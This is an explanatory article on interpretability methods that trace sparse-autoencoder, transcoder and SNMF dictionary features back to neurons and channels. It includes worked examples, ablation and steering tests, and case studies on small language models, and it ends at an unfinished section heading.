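# Tracing dictionary features back to the channels of a network layer

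## Channels, dictionary features and how one is traced to the other

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity, and a channel is one entry in that list. In a convolutional network, a common design for classifying images, each channel is a map of how strongly one filter responds at each position as it slides across the image. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the channels of most interest are the hidden neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer block that passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a wide layer of hidden neurons and back down to the original width.

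Some channels come close to standing for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Finding the channel for a concept is therefore not a simple matter of looking it up. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, use a stricter definition, which requires that two distinct concepts both activate the neuron strongly and that changing its value alter the model's behaviour on both.

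The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more concepts than it has channels by giving each concept its own combination of channels. This works reasonably well as long as few concepts are present at once. But Bricken and colleagues argue that training can produce polysemantic neurons even without superposition. They imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that token right and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires in two of the contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two contexts, even though it is harder to interpret.

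Researchers were learning combinations of channels in image models before unsupervised dictionaries came into use. An earlier method, Network Dissection, matched each labelled visual concept with a single filter. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead learned a weight for every filter in a layer, so that the weighted sum of the filters' thresholded maps would mark out the pixels showing, say, a dog. They worked mainly on AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 682 concepts with pixel-level labels, and also learned weights for recognising 1,189 concepts anywhere in an image. In the last convolutional layer, the learned weights did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts on the pixel task and 88.1% on the whole-image task. To find out how many filters a concept needs, they kept only those with the largest absolute weights and retrained. Performance on the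 pixel task peaked at 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Filters also served multiple concepts, and around 15% of those in the first layer were each the best single filter for at least 20. Later work kept both methods as baselines, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) includes a version of Net2Vec limited to 16 filters. Net2Vec requires labelled images for each concept, so it cannot find concepts that nobody thought to label.

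### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

A dictionary does without the labels. It is a learned set of directions, the features, whose weighted sums approximate the layer's activity on every input:

h ≈ Dz

The vector h holds the channel values. Each column of the matrix D is one feature, and each entry of z is a loading, which measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present on the input. The decoder weight D[j, l] is the amount that one unit of feature l adds to channel j when the dictionary rebuilds the layer. Dictionaries often have more features than channels, so the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity, the requirement that only a few loadings are nonzero on any one input, makes the problem tractable.

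The most common tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. Its encoder computes the loadings from the layer's activity, and its decoder rebuilds the activity from the loadings. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which in the notation above reads

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Dz + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

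The function σ is typically a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the two b terms are constant offsets. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ, the second penalises the total size of the loadings, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Barez and colleagues explain that SAE training typically holds each column of D at length 1. Without that constraint, the SAE could shrink all its loadings and stretch the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the loadings any sparser. The constraint also affects how D can be read after training, because it makes decoder weights comparable between features but not between channels.

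People attach meanings to features after training, often by reading the inputs on which a feature has its highest loadings. But training uses only the layer's activity, so a feature could reflect a regularity in the data that the rest of the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility and treat a feature's effects on the output as something to check separately.

### Three routes from a feature to its channels

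Different methods of tracing a feature to its channels can give different answers. For example, suppose a layer has three channels and a dictionary of two features, A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.8). On a certain input, A has a loading of 2 and B a loading of 1, so the channels take the values (1.6, 1.8, 0.8). A weighted sum of these values gives an output score, such as an image classifier's score for "bridge". With output weights of (0.1, 1.0, −0.5), the score is 1.56.

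| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder weight of A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Decoder weight of B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Amount A adds (loading 2) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | |
| Amount B adds (loading 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
| Channel value | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | |
| Output weight | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | |
| Contribution to the score | 0.16 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.56 |
| Part due to A | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.36 |
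| Part due to B | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.20 |

**Reading the decoder weights.** The quickest method is to pick the largest entries in A's column of D. Channel 1 ranks first, at 0.8. Flovik (2025) uses this method on image classifiers in *SALVE*, where D[j, l] determines how far to edit the weights attached to coordinate j. Flovik calls this number the feature's "contribution" to the coordinate, but its calculation uses no output score. The method needs no input and gives one ranking of channels that holds for every input.

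Ranking channels by decoder weight assumes that a given weight matters equally in every channel, which is often untrue. A weight of 0.8 is small in a channel whose values regularly reach 20, while a weight of 0.6 may account for nearly all of the value in a channel that seldom exceeds 1. Bricken and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for the neuron most similar to a given feature. Picking the neuron with the largest decoder weight sometimes missed a similar neuron that they could find by correlating neurons' activity with the feature's loading over some 40 million examples. They suggest this may be because neurons differ in scale.

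Tracing a feature to channels also requires choosing how to treat negative weights. Flovik ranks channels by the absolute size of their decoder weights, so a channel that the feature pushes down counts as much as one that it pushes up. In a layer where a ReLU keeps every channel at or above zero, a negative decoder weight can only offset what other features or the constant term contribute, and it is debatable whether such a channel "carries" the feature.

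**Multiplying by the loading.** The product z_l × D[j, l] is the amount that feature l puts into channel j on a particular input. For A these amounts are 1.6, 1.2 and 0. For a single feature on a single input, ranking channels by this product gives the same order as ranking them by decoder weight, because the loading multiplies the whole column by the same number. But the products also show that A supplies all of channel 1 and only two thirds of channel 2, with B supplying the rest. A researcher can also add up the products for several features, whereas adding raw decoder weights would count a barely present feature as much as a dominant one.

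This method depends on how accurately Dz reconstructs h. Any part of h that Dz fails to reproduce is assigned to no feature, so the channels that hold it will appear to carry less than they do. The loadings may also be inaccurate. Barez and colleagues describe a shrinkage effect in standard SAEs, in which the penalty on loadings keeps them low even when a feature is clearly present.

**Measuring contributions to an output.** Neither of these calculations uses the output weights, which change the answer in the example. Channel 1 has A's largest decoder weight and holds the most of A, but A raises the score by only 0.16 through channel 1, compared with 1.2 through channel 2. Channel 3 is active, at 0.8, but lowers the score by 0.4, which an analysis of activity alone would miss.

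*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to distinguish a channel's activity from its contribution, which is the part of an output score that an attribution method assigns to the channel on one input. A channel's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on later parts of the network. Activity reflects only the receptive field, while contribution combines both.

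In the example the contribution is just the channel's value times its output weight. Real networks usually have further nonlinear layers in between, so researchers replace the output weight with the gradient, the rate at which the score y changes as the channel changes:

contribution of channel j = h_j × ∂y/∂h_j

This formula assumes that the slope at one point can stand in for the effect of the channel's whole value, an assumption that can easily fail in a nonlinear network. Melander and colleagues describe the product as prone to noisy fluctuations and mostly use Integrated Gradients, a related method whose contributions add up to the score. The result of any such method also depends on the chosen score, so channel 1 could have mattered with different output weights.

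Another problem is that contributions are calculated per channel and don't separate the features. Channel 2's contribution of 1.8, for example, combines 1.2 from A and 0.6 from B. One remedy is to multiply loading, decoder weight and output weight, as the last rows of the table do, but this also relies on the assumptions about the reconstruction. The other is to compute contributions on many inputs and learn the dictionary from those. Melander and colleagues do this and call the resulting features modes. The entries of a mode then rank channels by their effect on the score, and how strongly the channels were active matters only through that effect.

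### Where the dictionary was trained

All of this assumes that a feature's entries correspond to the channels the researcher cares about. That depends on where in the network the dictionary is applied, and in a transformer, two places within the same MLP are easily confused.

The MLP's output is a sum over its hidden neurons. In the form that Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, use, with constant terms left out,

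MLP output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = Σ a_i v_i

where a_i is the activity of hidden neuron i and v_i is that neuron's vector of output weights. (In many recent models a_i is the value after an extra gating step.) Each neuron always writes the same vector v_i, and its activity sets the amount. The sum goes into the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every attention and MLP component adds its output.

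A dictionary trained on the hidden activity a has features with one entry per neuron, so each decoder weight belongs to a neuron and the routes above apply unchanged. Tracing a feature forward is easy. To find the direction that a feature writes into the residual stream, Shafran and colleagues multiply each of its entries by the matching neuron's output weights and add up the results. Bricken and colleagues, whose model has only one layer, continue the calculation to the scores for individual next tokens. Their formula approximates one normalisation step and is otherwise a chain of matrix products.

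Many published SAEs are trained on the MLP's output instead. Their features have one entry per coordinate of the residual stream, and these entries don't correspond to individual neurons. The coordinates also mean little in themselves. Barez and colleagues explain that a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately in the hidden layer, which makes the individual axes meaningful, while no operation singles out the axes of the residual stream, so a feature there may point in any direction. Listing the largest decoder weights of such a feature would produce an arbitrary-looking set of coordinates.

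Features can be traced back to neurons through the neurons' output weights. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) apply the SAE's encoder to each neuron's vector v_i, as though v_i were an MLP output. If a feature activates strongly, they identify the neuron as one that writes that feature. The encoder was trained on activations, but they justify applying it to weights by the sum above. MLP outputs are linear combinations of the v_i, so the two kinds of vector lie in the same space.

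The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Write e for the encoder's weights for one feature. Its reading of an actual MLP output, before any offset or threshold, is

e · Σ a_i v_i = Σ a_i (e · v_i)

so it splits exactly into one term per neuron, and e · v_i is what neuron i adds per unit of its activity. The threshold is another matter, since it applies to the total and has no natural share for each neuron. And the readings leave out the a_i. A neuron with a high e · v_i that hardly ever fires writes very little of the feature in practice.

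Features in a dictionary trained on the residual stream are less directly connected to any one layer's channels. The stream at any layer is the sum of everything that earlier components have written, so a feature found there may come from attention, any of several MLPs, or the original token embedding.

The word "neuron" is ambiguous too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a study of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, tests the neuron basis separately on MLP activations and on MLP outputs, alongside SAE features at several sites. In the MLP activations, a "neuron" is a hidden unit with its own nonlinearity, while in the MLP outputs it is a coordinate of the vector added to the residual stream.

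Image classifiers can be simpler. Flovik trains one SAE on the last pooled layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, where each coordinate is one filter's map averaged over the image. The classifier computes its class scores directly from these averages. Each decoder weight is therefore tied to one filter, and the classifier's weights correspond to the output weights in the example.

### Removing channels, keeping them, and adding a feature

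Every tracing method produces a list of channels, which researchers treat as a hypothesis and test by changing those channels and observing the effect on the output. In the general method Barez and colleagues describe, researchers compute a measure of performance on the intact network, compute it again with the chosen channels set to replacement values, and take the difference.

Zero ablation replaces the channel's value with zero. In the example, zeroing channel 2 lowers the bridge score by 1.8, from 1.56 to −0.24. B accounts for 0.6 of that drop, so the whole drop should not be credited to A. Mean ablation replaces the channel's value with its average over a set of inputs. If channel 2 averages 1.5, the score falls by only 0.3. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation removes everything the channel supplies, including a constant background that later layers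 may rely on, and some channels are rarely zero. Mean ablation keeps the background and removes what is particular to this input.

Ablation tests whether the selected channels are necessary, while a preservation test checks whether they are sufficient by removing all the others and measuring what still works. Keeping only channels 1 and 2, which carry A, gives a score of 1.96. This is higher than the intact network's score because the test removes the channel that was lowering it. The two tests can disagree. For example, ablation can mislead when several channels do the same job, because removing a sufficient set may change little.

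An off-target effect is damage that an intervention does to behaviour it was not aimed at, and some is to be expected when channels are polysemantic. If the example network has a second output with weights (−0.6, 0.8, 1.0), feature A has no effect on that output's score, because A's contributions through channels 1 and 2 cancel. The score of 1.28 comes from B alone. Zeroing channel 2 lowers it to −0.16, so an intervention aimed at A damages an output that A does not affect. For image classifiers, Flovik and Melander and colleagues look for such damage by measuring accuracy on classes they did not target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who erase concepts from language models, test the model's remaining knowledge of related subjects and of the world in general.

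Researchers can also intervene on the feature directly, without choosing channels. Subtracting A's part, 2 × (0.8, 0.6, 0), from the layer's activity leaves only B's part. The bridge score drops to 0.20 and the second score stays at 1.28. Bricken and colleagues do this in their language model by running a text up to the MLP, subtracting one feature's part of the activity, and then running the rest of the model.

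Steering instead adds or strengthens a feature in the layer's activity to change the output. Adding one unit of A raises the bridge score from 1.56 to 2.24. Bricken and colleagues hold a feature at the highest value they have observed for it and read the text the model then produces. Shafran and colleagues amplify a feature while a model continues the words "I think that", and score the continuations for the intended concept and for fluency. Flovik contrasts steering, which lasts only while someone applies it, with permanent edits to a model's weights. Steering also changes every channel in the feature at once, in fixed proportion, so when it works, it is good evidence that the feature's direction affects the model's output but rather weak evidence about any one channel.

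## Small language models: features spread over many neurons

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on the MLP of a one-layer language model, mainly to find units that were easier to interpret than neurons. They also checked whether the dictionary had simply reproduced the neurons, and found that it had not. This supported the use of dictionaries, but it also meant that a feature could be hard to trace to a short list of neurons.

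Their model has a single attention layer and a single MLP of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, then trained SAEs on about 8 billion records of the neurons' activity. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, but most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096, or eight per neuron. Of these, 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million examples and another 292 fired less than once in a million, while the remaining 3,600 or so fired at least that often.

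### A feature for Arabic script

One feature fires on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and perhaps other languages that use the Arabic script. It is convenient to study because a program can recognise the script from its characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its loading is above 5.

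The feature misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead. When a character takes up two tokens, the first feature typically fires only on the second token. Over 40 million tokens, its loading still has a correlation of 0.74 with a score for how likely the text is to be Arabic script.

The feature's three largest decoder weights in absolute size are all negative, and 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in either direction. A feature of length 1 spread evenly over 512 neurons would have weights of about 0.044 in absolute size, so quite a few neurons stand out, but the top three are odd choices for locating Arabic. This model's MLP uses a ReLU, so negative weights can only offset activity from elsewhere in the reconstruction. Ablating the top three neurons to remove the model's handling of Arabic would therefore target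 neurons whose reconstructed activations the feature lowers.

Bricken and colleagues don't describe what those three neurons respond to, but they do describe this for neurons linked to another feature, which fires on DNA sequences written as long strings of A, C, G and T. The neuron with the highest weight in that feature has no DNA among the examples that activate it most. A different neuron's activity correlates best with the feature, and DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the examples that activate that neuron.

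For Arabic, the most correlated neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is again only a small part of it. Many of the next tokens the neuron promotes most are Russian or Korean, but it promotes Arabic tokens only slightly on average. Bricken and colleagues consider this a sensible way to share a neuron, since a text is rarely in two of these languages at once. The neuron is also the best match for a Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. For a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, the best match has a correlation of 0.18 and also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses.

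The team also looked for Arabic script among the 20 examples that activate each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any, in a single example. Of its other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. This search could miss a neuron that responds strongly to Arabic but even more strongly to something more common, so the correlations are a useful second check. Together, the search and the correlations make a dedicated Arabic neuron very unlikely. They don't rule out a small group of neurons that jointly picks out Arabic, although 27 sizeable weights are hardly evidence of one.

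The feature affects the model's output. Most of its calculated effects on next-token scores are close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens gets a large boost. These tokens are Arabic characters or the fragments the model uses to build them. Such a calculation can overstate a feature's importance, for example if the feature fires only where something else has already made those tokens very unlikely. Bricken and colleagues therefore subtracted the feature from the layer's activity in real texts. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and the effect was larger where the feature had been more active. The only tokens the feature had been making less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model produced text that fitted their interpretation.

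These results are fairly convincing about the feature, but both interventions change all 27 neurons at once, so they give no reason to prefer any one neuron over the others.

Retraining the model changes the neurons more than the features. The team trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point, and found an Arabic feature there whose loadings had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first model. Across the whole dictionary, the median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. So even a correct list of neurons for Arabic would apply to only one trained model.

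### Most features are dense

Bricken and colleagues chose their detailed examples partly because these were easy to analyse, so the Arabic feature might have been unusual. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the work on another one-layer model and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. Nanda squared each feature's decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest few. About 4% of features were each accounted for well by a single neuron, and another 4% by between two and ten neurons. The remaining 92% were dense, meaning that even each one's top ten neurons held less than 35% of the total.

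Most features did not meet even this fairly lenient standard for a neuron list. However, Nanda found that the weights include more extreme values than a random direction would have, so the neurons are not interchangeable. SAE training may also add noise to the weights, making the underlying features look less sparse than they are.

Part of a feature's spread may have no effect on the model. The MLP in the Anthropic model has 512 neurons but writes into a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, so at least 384 independent directions of neuron activity add nothing to the stream. An SAE trained on the neurons still has to reconstruct activity in those directions. A neuron can therefore have a large decoder weight partly because of activity that never leaves the layer.

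The Anthropic SAE learned one feature for base64 with a dictionary of 512 features, and three with a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three fires mostly on letters, one on digits and one on strings that encode ordinary text. Their decoder weights are similar, and the SAE distinguishes them partly through encoder weights that point further apart. Ranking neurons by decoder weight would therefore probably give overlapping lists for the three features, even though they fire on different tokens.

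In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in a model much larger than the one-layer model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They randomly sampled features from a dictionary of about a million and correlated each feature's activity with that of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also looked at what some of the best-matching neurons responded to and found almost no resemblance to the features.

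The correlation of 0.3 is striking because it is the best result from a search through so many neurons. However, this dictionary came from the residual stream halfway through the model, so some of its features may come from attention. Low correlations with single neurons also don't establish how many neurons together would reproduce a feature. Even if features are spread over many neurons, a model might need only a few neurons for a particular task. In 2026, researchers found circuits of neurons that were as sparse and as faithful to the model as circuits of SAE features.

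### Explaining the layer without explaining its neurons

Soon after the Anthropic paper came out, a commenter on an online forum pointed out that "understanding the MLP" could mean understanding what the layer does for the rest of the network or understanding what its individual neurons are doing. A list of active features explains the first fairly well, since each feature has a recognisable trigger and a recognisable effect on the next token, and the layer's total effect is roughly the sum of these effects. But the list helps explain why a particular neuron, say neuron 472, fired only if the weights connecting features to that neuron are interpretable too. The commenter expected that they would not be, and that each neuron's value would be a long sum over apparently unrelated features.

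The commenter based this on the weights of one feature, the Arabic one, and guessed that it was typical. Nanda's 92% figure supports the guess. If most features put weight on many neurons, the average neuron must receive weight from many features.

Neuron 472's value is easier to describe on a single token, because only a few features are active at a time. The dictionary gives the value as a short sum of a contribution from each active feature, a constant and an error. But this sum only divides up the value after the neuron has produced it. The neuron fired because its input weights, applied to the residual stream, took it over a threshold, and the decoder doesn't describe those weights.

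The commenter did not see any of this as a problem. Later parts of a network receive only what the MLP writes into the residual stream, so the commenter considered the neurons an implementation detail and thought it would have been better to decompose the MLP's output. That seems right for explaining the network's behaviour, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to ablate or edit particular neurons and needs to know what else each one does.

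### Replacing the neurons with a derivative

A dense feature is also hard to trace back to the inputs that trigger it. When one neuron represents one concept, a researcher can read its input weights. A car neuron in an image model, for instance, might draw on earlier neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies. A dense feature involves hundreds or thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A neuron's input weights may matter a great deal on one token and hardly at all on another, depending on whether the neuron is on. Even a fully accurate list of neurons and weights may therefore not be enough to predict when the feature will fire.

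Four researchers tried to get around this during a two-week project in the winter of 2023–24, with a method called MLP linearization. They worked on two small open models, GELU-1L and GELU-2L, which have one and two layers. (GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU.) Suppose x is the vector that enters the MLP, w_j and b_j are neuron j's input weights and offset, g is the nonlinearity, and e_j is the weight that the SAE's encoder gives to neuron j. Before its own threshold, and leaving out a constant, the feature's score is

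r(x) = Σ e_j g(w_j · x + b_j)

with one term for each neuron. Its derivative with respect to x is a single vector:

v = Σ e_j g′(w_j · x + b_j) w_j

The vector v is the sum of the neurons' input weights, each scaled by the neuron's encoder weight and by the slope of its activation function at the current input. A neuron whose slope is near zero adds almost nothing. The method then uses v · x to approximate the feature's score, up to a constant, so a single direction in the residual stream represents the combined effect of all the neurons.

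In a one-layer model, x is essentially the current token's embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) plus what the attention heads add. The score therefore splits into a part from the token and a part from each head. Multiplying v by the embedding of each of the 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary ranks the tokens that should activate the feature directly. The researchers called this de-embedding. A similar calculation ranks the tokens that would activate the feature if a given head attended to them.

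One of their case studies was a GELU-1L feature that appeared to fire on an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark, as in Python code. Its strongest examples were nearly all of this kind, often followed by "django", a web framework. De-embedding ranked the expected token first, but it also gave a high score to ह, a character used in Hindi. When the team ran the model on a prompt containing that character, the feature's score rose on it, though less than on the bracket. The strongest examples had given no sign of this. Two of the attention heads appeared to supply the context by responding to tokens such as closing brackets and the openings of lists. One prediction failed, because the highest-ranked token for one of those heads, "Illustration", seemed to make no difference when the team tried it in prompts.

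### Where the derivative stops working

The team compared their approximation with the results of several interventions. One test used a feature that activates on the "'t" of "don't" and "doesn't". They appended one of five words to "The quick brown fox" and added the feature's direction v just before the MLP. The feature's score rose every time, by about 2.9 when the last word was "testing" and by 6.1 when it was "dont", which already activated the feature. In another test, they zeroed the token embedding or the attention output and compared the change in each feature with the predicted contribution. Predictions and results generally agreed on the 200 inputs that activated a feature most, but agreed less well on inputs drawn from across its activation range.

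The "'t" feature also produced the clearest failure of the linear account, which estimated that attention contributed very little, only 0.34 on one example excluding the start-of-text marker. From that estimate alone, the team would have concluded that attention was irrelevant. But when they replaced the attention output with one from a prompt on which the feature was inactive, the feature's activation changed by about 1.12. The swap includes the MLP's nonlinear response to losing the attention output, which a derivative taken at one point can't capture.

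The normalisation step before the MLP, which rescales the residual stream, also caused trouble. For a feature that fires on "it is" after punctuation, de-embedding gave sensible tokens only when the derivative left this step out, but leaving it out destroyed the agreement with ablation. For a feature that fires on "is" in writing about religion and politics, leaving it out improved the agreement on the broader set of inputs. The more readable explanation was therefore not reliably the more accurate one, and no single setting suited every feature.

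In GELU-2L, the team studied a second-layer feature for the quotation mark that opens a value in a Python dictionary, such as the one before "John" in {'name': 'John'}. They calculated v at 48 inputs and compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 highest-scoring inputs and 0.11 between those and the 24 lowest-scoring inputs. The direction therefore seems fairly stable when the feature fires, and averaging over many such inputs should give a better estimate of it. But it doesn't reliably explain why the feature stays off elsewhere. The team confirmed this by adding first-layer features one at a time before the second MLP. The linear account predicted their effects well when the starting prompt strongly activated the feature, but poorly when it did not.

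The team also traced the same feature to other features instead of neurons, to see whether this would give a shorter list. They found that 512 of the 16,384 features in the first-layer dictionary had scores more than two standard deviations from the average, though they had hoped that a handful would account for the feature.

MLP linearization is thus a quick way to generate hypotheses about what activates a feature, but those hypotheses still need testing. It doesn't identify the neurons responsible. Each neuron has its own term in the formula for v, and one could easily rank the terms by size, but the ranking changes with the input, and for a dense feature the list would be very long.

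Three of the four researchers, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, then tried removing the original neurons from the analysis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a transcoder, a wider MLP that learns to produce the original MLP's output from the same input while keeping few of its hidden units active. Each hidden unit serves as a feature and has two vectors, one for reading from the residual stream and one for writing back to it. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's loading multiplied by the dot product of its writing vector and the later feature's reading vector. Only the loading depends on the input, so the connection between the two features is the same on every text, whereas the derivative varied from text to text. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, an open language model, they judged 41 of 50 random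 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE. The drawback for tracing channels is that the transcoder's units are not the model's own neurons, so when one looks important, there is nothing in the original layer to ablate. Getting a list of real neurons short enough to test requires a dictionary trained from the start to keep each feature to a small group of neurons.

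## Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization: features built from neuron groups

One way to train such a dictionary is semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF). *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to the MLPs of several open language models. This paper was mentioned earlier under its other title, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. SNMF has no encoder. It approximates a table of a layer's recorded activity as the product of two smaller tables, and it limits each feature to a fixed number of neurons.

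### How the factorization works

The researchers run a set of texts through the model and record the activity of every hidden neuron in one MLP at every token. These records form a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF approximates it as

A ≈ ZY

Z has one column per feature and serves as the dictionary D, although lowercase z stood for the loadings in earlier formulas. Y holds the loadings, with one row per feature and one column per token. The researchers choose the number of features, k, in advance.

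"Semi-nonnegative" means that Y, which holds each feature's loading on each token, cannot contain negative numbers, while Z can. A loading of zero means the feature is absent from that token. Earlier work on images found that nonnegative factors tend to match parts of a picture, such as eyes and noses, and Shafran and colleagues wanted the same additive structure in MLPs. They leave Z unconstrained because the neurons in these models can take negative values.

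Both matrices start out random, and the algorithm then improves them in turn. With Y fixed, it solves for Z:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is ordinary least squares, which finds the features that best rebuild A from the current loadings. The small constant λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps the calculation stable when two features have nearly identical loadings. With Z fixed, the algorithm then updates Y:

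Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication, and the division and square root are also entrywise. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix, and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. ZᵀA measures how well each feature matches the activity at each token, and ZᵀZ measures how much the features overlap. The rule multiplies every loading by a nonnegative number, so no loading can drop below zero.

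As an example of the rule, suppose the only feature is (2, 1, 0) over three neurons and the neurons' activity on the only token is (4, 2, 1). The match is 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10, and the feature's overlap with itself is 5. A loading that starts at 1 is multiplied by √(10/5) and becomes 1.41. The next two rounds take it to 1.68 and 1.83, and it settles at 2, where the reconstruction is (4, 2, 0), which leaves out only the third neuron's activity. If the first two neurons had been at −4 and −2, the match would have been −10, the top of the fraction would have been zero, and the loading would have dropped to 0 in one round.

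Neither update makes the features sparse, so at each training step the researchers keep only the largest p% of entries in each column of Z, by absolute value, and set the others to zero. They also rescale each feature's loadings to a standard length and multiply the feature by the inverse factor, which leaves the product ZY unchanged.

They use a p of 1% for the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden neurons in each MLP, so they keep about 143 per feature. For GPT-2 Small, which has only 3,072, they keep 5%, or about 154.

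### What a feature specifies

The nonzero entries in each column of Z show which neurons belong to that feature. A researcher could also shorten an SAE feature by dropping its small decoder weights, but the rest of the dictionary would have been trained with those weights in place. SNMF drops small entries during training, so the remaining entries and the loadings can adjust.

The researchers still choose the length of the list, and every feature in a given model gets the same number of neurons, whether its concept needs a dozen or a thousand. A list of 143 neurons isn't particularly short either, and many SNMF features could also be dense by Nanda's standard.

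The tokens with the highest loadings in a feature's row of Y are the inputs that shaped it most. For example, one feature in the first layer of Llama has its highest loadings on "resonates", "resonating" and "resonate", and one in layer 23 has its highest on passages about stone carvings, forgotten texts and other historical records. But Y covers only the texts in the factorization, so Shafran and colleagues have to compare a feature with new activity by cosine similarity, whereas an SAE's encoder can compute loadings for any new text.

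The neurons' output weights supply the third part of the description, the direction that the feature writes into the residual stream:

f = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … = Σ z_j v_j

This sum includes only the selected neurons. The model's unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, so multiplying f by this matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes and which it suppresses.

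Negative entries are easier to interpret here than in the Anthropic model, whose neurons could never go below zero. A hidden neuron in Llama can be negative because the MLP multiplies its activation by a second number that can have either sign. A negative entry can therefore mean that a neuron goes negative when the concept is present and writes the reverse of its usual vector.

### Do the features respond to their concepts?

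The first test measures whether a feature responds to new text about its concept. The language model GPT-4o-mini reads the contexts where the feature is strongest and writes a short description. The researchers then generate five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they record the highest cosine similarity between the feature and the activity at any token. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the average for the fitting sentences and the average for the neutral ones, so a positive score means the feature responds more strongly to text about its concept than to neutral text.

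They ran this on several layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with between 100 and 400 features per layer. More than 75% of the SNMF features scored above zero. In Llama, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 2.99 means similarity was about 20 times higher on the fitting sentences, and a score of 0.48 means it was about 1.6 times higher. The researchers suggest that the first layer is easy to decompose because its input has passed through less attention and so mixes fewer concepts.

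SNMF did about as well as the published SAEs for these models, which other groups had trained on MLP outputs. It did better than SAEs that the team trained on the same hidden activity as SNMF, with 100 features each.

The training data make this result harder to interpret. The whole SNMF dataset was 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts, whereas the Anthropic SAEs were trained on billions of records. Matching published SAEs with so little data is impressive, but the SNMF features came from short, artificial sentences much like the ones in the test. The SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences were at a disadvantage, since SAEs usually need far more data. The team trained 252 of them and compared 2,520 checkpoints, but many features either fired too widely or never fired at all, especially in Gemma. Shafran and colleagues accept that more tuning could narrow the gap.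 They also note that SNMF's scores may be partly due to better descriptions, because Y links each feature clearly to its contexts.

### Steering with a whole feature

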